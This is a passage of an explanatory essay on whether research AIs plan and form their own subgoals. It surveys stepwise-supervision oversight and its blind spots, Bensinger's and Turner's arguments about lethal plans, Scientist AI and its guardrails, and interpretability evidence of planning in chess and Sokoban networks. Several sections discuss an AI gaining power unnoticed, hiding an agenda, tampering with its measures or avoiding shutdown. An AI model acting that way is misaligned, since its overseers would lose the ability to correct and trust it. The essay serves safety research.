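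In Karnofsky's version, the AI first thinks for a limited time with no access to the internet or to people. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. For a small fraction of these proposals, overseers pause the process and judge how sensible the step looks before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to that step. A person or a simple program carries out the other proposals, and the AI starts thinking about the next step. Because nothing that happens after a step affects training, training never rewards the AI for power it has quietly gained. Byrnes agrees that the method achieves this.

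But he thinks this may leave the AI unable to do anything important. To explain why, he asks readers to imagine being the AI. As you write an email, you are certain that the world will end just before you press Send, and that your boss will then be waiting at the gates of heaven to judge whether the email looked like a good idea. The world doesn't end, but you are just as certain that it will end before you send the next email. Even a lazy or disloyal employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but this AI doesn't care whether anyone reads its email.

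Such an AI has no reason to prefer a useful step to a useless one that looks just as good. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the whole design can't tell. Byrnes says the overseer would have to be able to pick the proposal out from a thousand or a million similar ones as the only one that moves the project forward, not just see that it makes sense.

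If useful proposals are rare, overseers must almost never approve useless ones, or most of what they approve will be useless. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is useful and that the overseers approve 95% of the useful ones. Out of a million proposals, they approve 950 useful ones. If they also approve 1% of the 999,000 useless ones, another 9,990 get through, and only about 9% of the approved proposals are useful. If they approve just 0.01% of the useless ones, about 100 get through, and about 90% of the approved proposals are useful. But if only one proposal in a million is useful, the same 0.01% error rate means that only about 1% of the approved proposals are useful. To get back to 90%, the overseers could approve only about one in ten million useless proposals.

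These percentages also apply to the AI's eventual work. If it learns to win approval every time and has no other preference, it will in effect pick its steps at random from the proposals overseers would approve. If overseers wrongly approve even 1% of useless proposals, the AI would take about ten useless steps for every useful one.

That may not matter if each step takes little money and time. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing a lidar asks to buy an official laser safety standard for $225. If it made ten wasted purchases for each useful one, a useful document would cost about $2,500, a small expense for a carmaker. But ten wasted trials for each useful one would ruin a cancer project if each trial took a year.

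Byrnes also uses the laser standard to show why an AI's confusion is hard to oversee. The AI says it wants the document because it isn't sure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of pulse, but it may already know and be saying this only because it sounds responsible. The overseer can ask herself whether she would be unsure, but she can't see whether the AI is. Training therefore favours steps that look as if they would clear up the AI's confusion, and these may not be the steps that actually would. If research largely consists of finding out what you don't know, this is a serious handicap.

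A similar problem arises when an AI is right for reasons that people can't follow. In a famous game, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that experts found strange but that turned out to be very strong. Overseers who judged moves by how sensible they looked would have discouraged it.

Supporters of the method have a partial answer. Its later form is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its developers have tried it in a few test environments. According to *MONA*, overseers can base their approval on the AI's own explanation, on a forecasting exercise or on thousands of hours of research into what the step might lead to, but not on what happened afterwards. Byrnes worries that audits thorough enough to work would come close to redoing the project, but the overseers need to audit only a few steps. Spending a thousand hours on one step in every thousand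 would average an hour per step. The AI would then have to learn good judgement from a small number of very careful verdicts.

The method can also work without any loss of performance. OpenAI reported in 2023, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that rewarding a model for each correct step in a mathematical solution worked significantly better than rewarding it for correct answers, even when the researchers scored only the final answers. Byrnes had allowed for this, saying that the method might not reduce the performance of the AIs of the time and might even improve it. But someone checking a step in a solution can usually see everything that bears on it in the lines above, which isn't true of the question about the bolts.

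Byrnes also doubts that the method would keep a useful AI from planning and setting its own subgoals, though he accepts that the overseers could control what training rewards. If the AI can think for an hour before each proposal, training will reward whatever makes that hour productive, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, breaking a problem into subgoals and predicting how the overseers will react. The AI will probably also come to prefer some futures to others, because its overseers' verdicts depend partly on what they expect to happen. Training won't remove those preferences as long as they help the AI get approval. Byrnes wouldn't worry about an AI that could think only briefly, but he wouldn't expect it to do much useful work either.

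Byrnes's argument assumes the brain-like AI he expects in future. He warns that it may not apply to language models, and that his complaints may have good answers he hasn't found. If an AI learned almost everything by imitation, he would mostly side with Karnofsky, because it would plan only where both the goal and the method were typically human, and neither is typical in a coup against humanity. But he doubts that imitation alone could produce an AI able to transform the world.

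A model trained to imitate a large body of engineering writing will suggest useful steps much more often than one time in a thousand. If one proposal in five is useful and overseers wrongly approve 1% of the rest, about 96% of the proposals they approve will be useful. The danger is that training for approval gradually teaches the model to make its useless proposals more convincing, so that overseers approve more of them.

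### Dangerous plans and the choice between them

Carlsmith and Byrnes both look for the danger in the AI's goals. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky, thinks it lies mainly in the task. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he considers the very ambitious task of inventing a way to simulate a whole human brain on a computer at high speed. He thinks that if we picked a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knew only that it would accomplish this task, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

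Bensinger gives three reasons why a plan for doing something this hard would be dangerous. Anyone who can do it has usually gained enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. And people are both a resource, because our bodies, food and air are made of useful material, and a threat, because we could build a rival AI. If Bensinger is right, it hardly matters whether the AI plans or sets its own subgoals, because a person who followed the plan without understanding it would be just as dangerous.

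Ngo, who is also worried about AI, objected that agents trying to achieve goals are the core of the problem and that Bensinger was wrong to treat this as a misconception. One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that lethal plans would be the majority. Weighting plans by length normally favours short ones, because each extra binary digit halves a plan's chances. If it takes twenty extra digits to describe how to seize the world's computers, a plan that includes this step is about a million times less likely to come up. Such plans would be the majority only if they succeeded more than a million times as often. That might be true for a hard enough task, since vast resources can make up for mistakes that would ruin a modest plan, but it is hard to believe for a task like inventing a cheaper lidar.

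Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where convergent instrumental goals come from, objects to Bensinger's claim that most plans that achieve something hard are dangerous. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he points out that the usual claim is instead that most goals give an AI a reason to seek power. You can't say what most plans are like without deciding how likely each one is, and Turner argues that this amounts to an assumption about the AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it works out what to do next.

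Turner thinks that people who locate the danger in the task are quietly assuming an AI that chooses like this:

f(Plans) = the plan p in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

An AI that rejected every harmful plan and picked the best of the rest would choose differently. Suppose the best plan overall has a 90% chance of success and the best harmless plan has an 80% chance. Researchers call this ten-point gap the alignment tax. No AI can change the size of the gap, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance depends on the AI. Turner grants that if a goal had no harmless route at all, the danger would come from the task itself.

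The people overseeing an AI can also be part of how it chooses plans. If Carlsmith's overseers reject any step that gathers more computing power than the project needs, they change which plans get carried out, even if most of the successful plans are dangerous.

One commenter replied to Turner with a comparison from physics. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, you could track every particle and work the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but nobody would therefore attribute your failure to your psychology. In the same way, "most successful plans are lethal" might be a good first explanation of why a real project would go wrong, even though a better way of choosing plans is possible.

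The comparison depends on there being many particles and on their moving blindly. With a hundred particles, more than 55 would be on a given side about one time in seven. With ten thousand, the chance of more than 5,500 being there is less than one in a billion trillion. Nothing in the door or the gas favours one side. But developers reject many kinds of behaviour when they train an AI, and the AI learns from people who mostly don't make lethal plans, so training isn't blind in this way. The commenter accepted that AI might not be like the gas, and complained only that Turner hadn't shown that it isn't.

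Bensinger does address training. He thinks current methods are on course to produce AIs whose plans are more like random plans than like those of a civilisation of brilliant people, though he admits in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. He says we can usually trust plans in everyday life because they are weak or because human minds made them, and that neither will be true of an advanced AI's plans. He doesn't think training on human writing solves this, since a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a person can model clouds without being a cloud.

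Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, answered that you can describe any training process as random choice with some bias, so Bensinger needs to say what the bias is and why it is worse than the bias in human learning. Another commenter thought it was enough that the two biases differ. Pope replied that people's biases also differ without making them all hostile to one another. He also thought that training on human writing gives networks somewhat human biases. This disagreement is about how trained networks choose, so counting plans won't settle it.

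Turner allows that training an AI hard for success might by default produce one that picks dangerous plans, partly because so many successful plans are dangerous. This weaker claim is much closer to what Soares and Byrnes argue, and experiments could test it, unlike the claim about random plans.

### The AI that builds football stadiums

David Johnston makes a related complaint about MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the threat of human extinction from AI. His *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* opens with a joke argument that a person he will meet tomorrow probably has more than a million children. The number of children is a non-negative integer that fits in 32 binary digits, and more than 99.9% of such integers are greater than a million.

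Johnston thinks that MIRI replaces a specific fact about an AI with a vaguer one that follows from it, and then reasons only from the vaguer fact. This is like knowing that a quantity is a number of children, but reasoning only from the fact that it is an integer. For example, an AI that builds football stadiums on its own must behave in many goal-directed ways. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate anyone who threatens them, so by this reasoning the stadium builder probably will too. But building a stadium requires the AI to do things like order steel and hire contractors, and nothing about the job requires it to eliminate anyone.

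The strength of this objection depends on how rare stadium builders are. Suppose that out of a thousand goal-pursuing systems, 990 would eliminate threats and ten wouldn't. If a hundred of the thousand build stadiums, at least 90 of those are dangerous, but if only ten do, all of them could be harmless. One critic argued that systems able to finish long projects are typical goal-pursuers, so the general rule should apply to them. Johnston answered that any particular job is a tiny part of everything goal-pursuing systems might do. Neither could say how common each kind of system is, which is the same gap Turner found in Bensinger's argument.

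Johnston also considers how developers might build such an AI. They might combine many narrow systems, each doing work close to what it did in training, or train one system in a detailed simulation where they could watch how it behaves. In either case, he thinks the training would explain all the goal-directed behaviour the job needs, so there would be no need to assume that the AI also has a general drive to pursue goals.

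His critics pointed out that real builders have to deal with squatters, dishonest contractors and hostile officials. Johnston accepted that an AI under attack might need to eliminate threats. But an AI that fights off hackers does not need to resist instructions from the people entitled to give them. Another critic thought that power would be much more useful for an open-ended goal, such as earning as much as possible from a stadium, than for building the stadium. Johnston replied that he was describing a task the AI completes and was not assuming that it wants anything.

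Soares would say that it wants something, at least in his behaviourist sense, because it keeps building no matter what gets in its way. Johnston's objection shows that little follows from wanting in this sense, but it doesn't address the argument about Alice, which rests on the particular habits an AI would pick up from researchers. Johnston also considers a more general version of this idea, in which a sufficiently intelligent AI picks up the traits that goal-pursuers share. He thinks the evidence for it is weak, and that theories of machine learning this ambitious rarely turn out to be right.

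People also already know how to build and inspect a stadium. One critic argued that for a goal like eliminating all disease, nobody could make a good enough simulation or divide the work into familiar pieces. Johnston thinks such a project differs from building a stadium only in degree. It would take a great deal of exceptionally good science, negotiation and project management, but he thinks we would still recognise all of it.

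## Proposals for AI that does science without goals of its own

Some researchers want to avoid the question of what a research AI might come to want, so they propose a system whose core only makes predictions. People, or ordinary code that people can read, would do any planning. The best-known design is Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

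### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and the inference machine uses them to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The world model keeps multiple theories rather than settling on one, and weights each by how well it explains the data and how short it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight.

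Suppose that the lidar prototype loses range on summer afternoons, either because the laser drifts as it warms up or because sunlight swamps the detector. If both theories fit the data equally well but the sunlight theory takes one more binary digit to write down, their weights are two thirds and one third. Cooling the laser has a 90% chance of restoring the range under the drift theory and a 10% chance under the sunlight theory, so the inference machine gives a probability of 63%. A system that picked the better theory would have given 90%. Bengio and colleagues think the average is safer, because a plausible theory that predicts a disaster still affects the answer even when another theory is more probable.

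Scientist AI also treats text differently than a language model does. If a document claims that lasers of this type never drift, the system records that somebody wrote this, and treats the truth of the claim as one possible explanation. The writer might instead have been mistaken or trying to sell lasers. The design should therefore let the system learn from people's writing without copying their aims.

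Scientist AI would propose theories and then experiments to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that the AI doesn't need to be an agent for this cycle to work, and point out that non-agentic AI has already helped science, for example by predicting how proteins fold.

### Which parts of agency it removes

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into two categories has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if its developers give one category twice the weight of the other.

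The Scientist AI proposal is based on the view that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to pose the dangers the proposal is meant to prevent. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can only give probabilities. It also keeps no memory between questions, because an agent has to store its goal somewhere while pursuing it.

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways in which Scientist AI could become an agent. The simplest is that someone connects it to the kind of program Yudkowsky warned about, which carries out whatever the AI proposes. They would use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to block answers that seem too likely to cause harm, but they say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

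Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will fail, savers may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas announcing that the bank is sound might have kept it sound. Either prediction would have been correct, so the AI would in effect be choosing the bank's fate. People could prevent this by asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, but that answer may be wrong once people do see it. A question with contradictory assumptions also leaves the AI free to choose its answer, because all answers are equally valid. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions.

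Asking for a plan is riskier, because the best plan may contain the subgoals that worry Soares even if the system that wrote it has no goals of its own.

Finally, one of the theories might contain something like an agent with a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to work against this, since an agenda that takes ten extra bits to describe cuts a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. But that protects only against agendas that don't help explain the data. If the longer theory made the data 1,024 times more probable, the two effects would cancel out.

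### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article on a Canadian website. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and testing core parts of Scientist AI. Be Giant's article, from November, still described the system as under construction.

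LawZero's main theoretical result, also from July 2026, is a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with a hidden aim (Bengio, Richardson et al., *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). The argument's central condition is that training must never favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This is stricter than stepwise supervision, which still rewards an AI for pleasing its overseer.

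Training passes through many imperfect predictors on its way to a good one, and it might stop at a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. They group predictors by how large their training error is, and prove that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

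R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

To show why R should be tiny, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot might need to send 100 harmful replies to each of 100 people to severely harm them all, so the guardrail would have to make 10,000 wrong judgements. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000.

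Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example depends heavily on it. A single false belief about what harms vulnerable people could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and R might then be closer to one in a hundred. They accept that nobody can calculate C or R directly. Tests could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't show that R is small.

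The theorem also covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, search for information and use tools. They reply that the scaffold or people can do these things, as long as the scaffold's goals are explicit and audited. If part of the scaffold learns which tools to use, its training should reward it for improving the predictions rather than for its effects on the world.

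So the whole system may well plan, even if the predictor doesn't. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a system is safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agents built on the predictor among its current research.

### Dividing research among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes dividing the work among a large collection of AI services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then stops. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can become more capable and cover almost any task without any single system pursuing an overall aim.

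In the lidar project, one service might propose filters, another might simulate how they behave in heat, and a third might look for faults in the winning design. The engineers would decide what to ask for next. Once the simulation service has delivered its results, it has no use for a test chamber and no plans that cancelling the project would interrupt.

A person or an AI service still has to divide up the work and, as Wentworth's failed proof suggests, divide it again whenever an approach fails. While a service is doing this, it is reasoning about the overall aim. In Drexler's approach, planning can also be a bounded task, in which several services propose plans, others criticise them and people choose. This involves explicit planning, but no planner needs to keep a goal after delivering its plan.

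Drexler doesn't claim that this makes agents harmless or unlikely. A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The comment adds that anyone with safe components could probably build a dangerous agent from them, but that this is a poor reason to reject the approach because the same is true of almost any progress in AI.

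### Why people turn tools into agents

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives the strongest objection to both proposals. Branwen uses "tool AI" for a system that only gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, and "agent AI" for one that acts on its own. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools in the market and learn better than them.

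In the market argument, Branwen expects companies to remove people from the process because waiting for human decisions slows it down and because people may stop adding anything useful. Slow decisions are a crippling disadvantage in automated trading, for example. When people and chess programs first played as teams, the people chose most of the moves. Later they chose among moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies were indeed concentrating on general-purpose agents.

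A tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical case where you ask a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources you have. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

The learning argument is more important for research, because it implies that a tool would be worse even at understanding things. Suppose a lidar stops working above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and you want to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Testing at random temperatures takes something like a thousand tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten, because each test halves it. A system that receives a fixed set of data can't do this. Branwen gives examples of the same advantage at every level of machine learning, from choosing which part of an image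 to examine to designing whole networks. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but it surpassed people only after playing against itself and exploring positions that never came up in the human games it learned from.

Branwen also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool in principle, since it can always choose just to answer questions. This argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how much better the agent will be. The advantage may be small where a huge fixed dataset already covers the subject. Byrnes's rough figures on pretraining support this.

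Most of Branwen's examples also involve very limited choices. A ten-line program can find the middle of a temperature range, and AlphaGo's moves in games against itself affected nothing outside the computer. The examples show that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, but not that it must have lasting goals or act in the world without anyone's approval.

### Choosing an experiment

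Experiments are where the two sides meet. Branwen counts choosing them among the actions that make agents better learners, and Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI can choose them without becoming an agent. They use expected information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce your uncertainty, on average, about which theory is true. If each theory has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

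U = −Σ p log₂ p

and the expected information gain of an experiment is

U(now) − Σ P(result) × U(after that result)

with the second sum taken over all the possible results.

Suppose new data have made the drift theory and the sunlight theory equally likely, so that U is one bit. If the engineers cool the laser, the range has a 0.9 chance of recovering if the drift theory is true and a 0.1 chance if the sunlight theory is true. Either result would leave one theory with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Cooling the laser therefore has an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

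They could instead wait for a cloudy day. Cloudy days are darker but also cooler, so either theory might explain an improvement. If the chance of recovery is 0.6 under the sunlight theory and 0.4 under the drift theory, either result leaves one theory with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. That leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.03 bits. The engineers would need at least 19 cloudy days to learn as much as they would by cooling the laser once.

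A program that ranks experiments in this way is doing means-end reasoning. It predicts how far each experiment would close the gap between the present uncertainty and the certainty that people want, and picks the one that would close the most. Because it represents the alternatives and compares them, it is also planning explicitly, though only one step ahead. Scientist AI therefore keeps planning in research but moves some of it into a short formula, with a goal that people wrote and can read.

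Because there are too many possible experiments to rank, Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose experiments with a probability that rises with the expected gain. If the probability were proportional to the gain, the network would propose cooling the laser about 95% of the time and waiting for clouds about 5%. It could learn this from imagined experiments. Once trained, it might propose a good test without comparing alternatives, as an experienced engineer does, so it wouldn't need explicit planning at that stage.

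Expected information gain can only rank experiments by how well they distinguish between theories that have already been proposed. If the real cause is dust on the window, cooling the laser won't reveal it unless the world model already includes the dust theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. They would start the system with every theory people have proposed, but nothing guarantees that it will find a better one. They also say that researchers have so far tested methods for generating theories only in particular fields, on theories short enough for a small network to write.

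The formula doesn't lead the program to set subgoals either, as long as the program looks only one step ahead. Suppose that cooling the laser requires a test chamber, which the engineers don't have. Building a chamber reveals nothing about the lidar, so its expected gain is zero, and the program will recommend waiting for clouds. If the program looks two steps ahead, it will calculate that building a chamber and then cooling the laser gains 0.53 bits, while two cloudy days gain less than 0.06, so it will recommend the chamber. Nobody gave the program this goal, so the chamber is a subgoal it set itself, much like those the General Problem Solver formed from unmet preconditions.

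Looking much further ahead could also produce lasting subgoals. A program that tried to learn as much as possible about any subject over ten years would have convergent instrumental goals, such as getting money and avoiding shutdown, even if its only goal were learning. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system might tamper with whatever measures its information gain. They would stop it from considering experiments that would do this, and have the guardrail check the rest for danger.

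When developers write an explicit program to choose experiments, they set how many steps ahead it looks and can read that number in the code. If they train a network to choose the experiments instead, they have to infer how far ahead it looks from its behaviour or internals.

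## Whether competent systems plan internally

Some researchers have tried to prove what any competent system must have inside it. Others have examined the internals of particular networks to see whether those networks plan.

### Reading predictions from an agent's choices

An agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this for a simplified kind of world in *General agents contain world models* (2025). In their paper, a world model is an estimate, with limited error, of the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. People also use the term more broadly, for anything from video generators to learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

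Their world has a fixed, finite list of states and at least two actions. Each action moves the agent to another state with a probability that never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and never chooses at random.

A goal is a list of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest list. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

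The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot on a lidar production line can turn a screw to align the laser, and that this works 70% of the time. You ask it to turn the screw 100 times, starting each time from a misaligned laser, but first it must press one of two buttons. The left button bets that the screw will work 60 times or fewer, and the right button bets that it will work more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the right button, but if you raise the threshold to 80, it presses the left one. By trying every threshold, you can find where the robot switches, which will be close to 70. This tells you roughly how often the screw works, without looking inside the robot or turning the screw yourself.

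An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has an error. Richens and colleagues proved that

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For an action that works half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals 100 deep must have an estimate within about 0.075 of the truth. If it can handle only goals 10 deep, the error could be 0.25. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must have an estimate within 0.075 if it can keep that up to a depth of about 900.

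The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an event has probability 0.01, the error at depth 100 could be about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents they trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The predictions were still accurate on average, and they got more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

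### Agents with one-step goals

An agent doesn't need a world model if it has to reach each goal in a single action. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, reveal nothing about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

An AI trained by stepwise supervision might still need to plan internally. If its overseers approve a step because of what they expect it to lead to next year, the easiest way for the AI to predict their verdict may be to predict the step's effects over the next year.

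### Why a world model is not yet a planner

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to build a world model, but Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. Training might have given the robot a table that lists the right button for every threshold. Its choices would still reveal that the screw works 70% of the time, even though the robot never predicts anything.

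*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* divides an agent into a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The theorem covers only the world model.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that the proof requires little planning, because an agent can do as well as possible on the proof's goals by making the right first choice and then moving at random. In a finite world where it can get anywhere, it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action the required number of times. Only the first choice takes any knowledge. This works because the goals have no deadline, whereas a company that wants a new lidar can't wait for an AI to find a design at random.

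The theorem also doesn't support the claim that an AI must set subgoals nobody gave it, since whoever sets the goal lists all the subgoals. And because the list of states is fixed, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that invents something not on the list.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth explains his much stronger conjecture that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of outcomes very probably contains both a world model and a search process. A proof would come close to showing that such systems must plan explicitly. Wentworth had no proof when he set out the problem, and he doesn't count results that are only about behaviour, so the theorem about world models doesn't settle the conjecture.

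A reader of his post suggested a possible counterexample much like the lidar factory that works by trial and error. A computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the ones that gathered the most, and builds more like them. The reader added that training the computer to predict how well a robot would do could speed this up, and would give it an obvious world model and search process. Planning may therefore save time without being necessary for every successful system.

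### Extending the theorem

Several papers published in 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes extended it to agents that choose partly at random and can't always see which state they are in, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser than the original. For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error at a depth of about 100 could be 0.12 instead of 0.075.

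The original theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal in a certain set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that it is competent on average. But if the agent falls 10% short of the best possible on average, Nayebi's bound on the error never drops below 0.1, however deep the goals are. An agent also needn't learn anything that its goals never test.

Nayebi also proved that a competent agent that can't see everything needs memory to tell apart histories that look the same now but lead to different futures. Scientist AI has no memory between questions, so in a long project people or a scaffold would have to keep the record.

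*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rebuttal. It proves that if goals can be deep enough, any imperfect agent that chooses by looking only at the current state and the goal must fall below any fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on some goal. This is because small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 1% worse than the best possible at each subgoal has about half the best agent's chance of success after 69 subgoals and less than a ten-thousandth of it after 1,000. Richens and colleagues' point that even a poor agent must have a very accurate world model if it can handle deep enough goals may therefore apply to few real agents.

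Lu and colleagues replaced the general guarantee with local ones. If an agent is reliable at goals that test a specific action in a specific state, it must be able to predict the result of that action well. With the same numbers as before (P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100), the error is at most about 0.037. The agent may be badly wrong about everything else. An AI could therefore predict accurately how a laser drifts but have little idea how its engineers would react if it disabled their cancel command.

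### Looking ahead in chess

To find a plan inside a network, researchers usually start by training a probe, a simple program that reads some fact from the network's internal activity. They then change that activity and see whether the network behaves differently, because the probe alone can't show that the network uses the information.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. They studied the network alone, which processes a position once and picks a move.

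"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on about 22,500 chess puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The knight move looks like a mistake unless you see the rook move coming.

The probe predicted where the piece would land on the third move, the rook's move in this example, with 92% accuracy. Its accuracy was 15% on a copy of the network with random connections.

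Leela's network stores information separately for each square of the board. The researchers then replaced the activity for one square with activity from a slightly different position. When they did this to the square where the third move would land, the chance Leela assigned to the right move fell sharply. The average drop would take a 50% chance down to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%, leaving out the square where the first move lands and the one they had altered to make the new position.

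They also cut one of the network's roughly 1.5 million links, which often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower a 50% chance of playing the correct move to 18% or less. Stopping the network from working out what the piece could do after the third move had an effect at least that large in 60% of the puzzles they tried it on.

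In many of these puzzles, Leela uses information about a later move to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, which explicit planning requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

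*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned habits can override its look-ahead. This illustrates Carlsmith's distinction between being able to plan and acting on a plan.

Leela's developers also trained it in an unusual way, by having it imitate the results of searches that an earlier version had made with the search program. It may have learned to look ahead because it was copying a planner, so its look-ahead doesn't show that training on outcomes alone would produce the same ability.

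### Plans in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, with no planner to copy and no built-in world model or search program. But its designers gave it a memory laid out like the board, and it does three rounds of computation before each move.

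The researchers counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already worked out a lot about its future moves.

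When the researchers drew these predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one puzzle, the network started with an obvious route, which turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box's route led to.

Finally, the researchers wrote different plans into the network's memory, and the player carried them out. This is the strongest evidence that a trained network plans explicitly, because the network represents possible routes, drops those that won't work, and follows the ones it keeps. Nobody told it which box should go to which target, so it also sets some of its own subgoals, which are harmless and end with the puzzle.

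### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one fragment of text at a time. A model completing a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead to it.

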